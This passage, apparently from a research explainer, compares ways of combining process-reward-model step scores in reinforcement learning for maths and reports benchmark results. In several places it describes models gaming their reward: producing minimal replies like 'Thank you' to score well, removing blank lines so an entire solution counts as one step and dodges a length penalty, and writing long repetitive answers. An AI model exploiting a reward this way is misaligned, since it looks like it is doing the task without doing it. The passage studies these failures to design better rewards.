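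The minimum also has a weakness that better step scores might not fix. Deleting the six solving steps from the example would raise its minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. Neither padding a response nor finishing the problem raises the minimum, so the safest response is one with few chances to go wrong, such as, at the extreme, "Thank you".

Cheng and colleagues attribute those replies to the PRM, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows. That is fair, since a PRM shouldn't reward "Happy Birthday" as a step towards solving an equation. But even a PRM that judged correctness perfectly would not make a sum or a minimum safe. A sum would still reward true but useless lines, just as summing human trainers' praise can let an agent collect it by going in circles, and a minimum would still accept a correct but unfinished solution. Something else, such as an answer check or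 a judgment of the whole response, has to establish that the answer is complete.

The way training compares responses can create further loopholes. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline that penalised responses with more steps. Their software split responses into steps at blank lines, and the model learned to leave none, so an entire solution counted as one step.

### Step scores designed for adding

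A sum can work if developers train the step scores for that purpose. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a model to predict h(t), the chance that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that it was still reachable before. The chance that a solution succeeds is then the product of all the terms 1 − h(t). They used

rₜ = log(1 − h(t))

as the reward for each step, so the sum of the rewards is the logarithm of the chance of success. If answer B's scores are values of 1 − h, each step earns −0.22, the total is −0.67, and the implied chance of success is 51%.

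No step can score above zero, so filler can't raise the total. A mistake that the system later corrects may lower the total only slightly, because the right answer was still reachable. This resembles scoring by regret, except that the loss is a drop in the probability of success.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with several rewards. The scores in the table are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Every reward except the one in the last row works without answer checks during reinforcement learning.

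| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sum of ordinary PRM scores | 36.9% |
| Sum of the logarithms of ordinary PRM scores | 35.3% |
| Minimum-based rule from *Stop Summation* | 42.2% |
| Sum of 1 − h | 36.8% |
| Sum of log(1 − h) | 48.5% |
| Answer checks only | 43.7% |

Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern is still informative. Taking logarithms of ordinary PRM scores, which made their sum equivalent to a product, didn't help. Neither did summing the new scores without logarithms. The method needed scores trained so that their product is a probability of success, and a formula that combined them as a product.

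The failures also took different forms. Responses became long and repetitive with the sum of ordinary scores, but very short with logarithms of those scores, which makes sense because each step could only lower the total. Responses also shrank with the sum of 1 − h, even though an extra step could only add to the total, so a simple incentive to write more or less doesn't explain every case.

These reward models were trained on Math-Shepherd, a set of solutions with automatic step labels, so the experiment doesn't test sums of human ratings. The need to match scores to the formula should still apply to a labelling guide. If developers plan to multiply ratings, for example, raters should judge whether each step is right given the earlier ones.

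### Step scores as a fallback

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when answer checks provide nothing to learn from. It builds on GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every answer is wrong, the rewards are all equal, so the model learns nothing from them. With eight answers and a 5% chance of success each, this happens 66% of the time.

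VeriGate uses the answer checks when some of the sampled answers are right and others are wrong. When all are wrong, it switches to a PRM and, for each step, adds up the scores from that step onwards. It then subtracts the average of these sums across the whole group of answers and divides by their standard deviation, which controls the size of the updates.

Agrawal and colleagues also removed the gate and tried the product of the step scores as a single reward for the whole answer. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

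| Use of step scores | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product, as one reward per answer | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Sum of the scores from each step onwards | 27.8% | 21.7% |
| Each step's own score, without adding later ones | 25.3% | not tested |

Training on answer checks alone averaged 24.8%. The gate mattered more than the choice between sums and products, and without it the normalised sums did much better than the product. This counts against the view that summation is the main problem, but the product also lost the information about which steps were good, so the two methods differed in more than their formulas. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the ungated product did almost as well as answer checks, and VeriGate beat them by only 1.6 points.

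Errors in the PRM seem to explain much of the product's failure. On a set of hard problems, the PRM used in training gave the product-trained model's answers an average score of 0.51, but a different PRM gave them only 0.03. VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 with the first PRM and 0.14 with the second. Fewer than 2% of either model's answers were right, so the score of 0.51 reflected features that one PRM rated highly. Wrong answers that scored highly were also longer than other wrong answers and had more steps. Extra steps can't raise a product, but they barely lower it if the PRM scores each one close to 1.

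Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every summed reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves VeriGate's updates unchanged. The proof doesn't cover a PRM that overrates every *step* by the same amount. If that amount is 0.5, the sum from the first step of a ten-step answer rises by 5, while the sum from the last step rises by only 0.5. VeriGate can therefore still favour steps with long continuations, although the gate limits the damage by restricting how often those sums affect training.

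### Mixed and learned rules

Developers can also combine the rules. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful steps by a penalty for each of four kinds of low-value step:

Φ = Π(1 − λₖrₖ),

where rₖ is the share of steps of kind k and λₖ is below 1. If 20% of the steps are redundant and λ is 0.5, the penalty multiplies the reward by 0.9. The researchers chose this form because in a sum, a good score for length can cancel out poor quality, while in a pure product one bad category can reduce the whole reward to zero. A separate factor lowers the reward slightly as answers get longer, but being short earns nothing unless the useful content remains.

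A developer could also learn the rule from data. *Inductive Bias Extraction and Matching for LLM Prompts* (2025) did this for language tasks split into several component scores. For classification, the researchers used logistic regression, which fits a weight to each component. For ranking, they got the best results by ranking the candidates on each component and multiplying the ranks, which needs no fitting and favours balanced candidates. Step scores are harder to fit because their number varies. A developer could instead give the regression the minimum score, the mean score and the number of steps, and fit it to human judgments of whole answers. The fitted weights would suit answers like those in the data, but reinforcement learning could push the model towards answers that the weights no longer suit.

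Learning both the step scores and their total from outcomes alone is riskier. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested their model without labels for where each wrong solution first failed. It chose a right answer to 47.0% of MATH problems when picking from eight solutions, but only 38.2% when picking from 128, so more solutions gave it more chances to pick a convincing mistake. Using a tenth of the labels raised the result with 128 solutions to 47.6%, and using all of them raised it to 56.6%.
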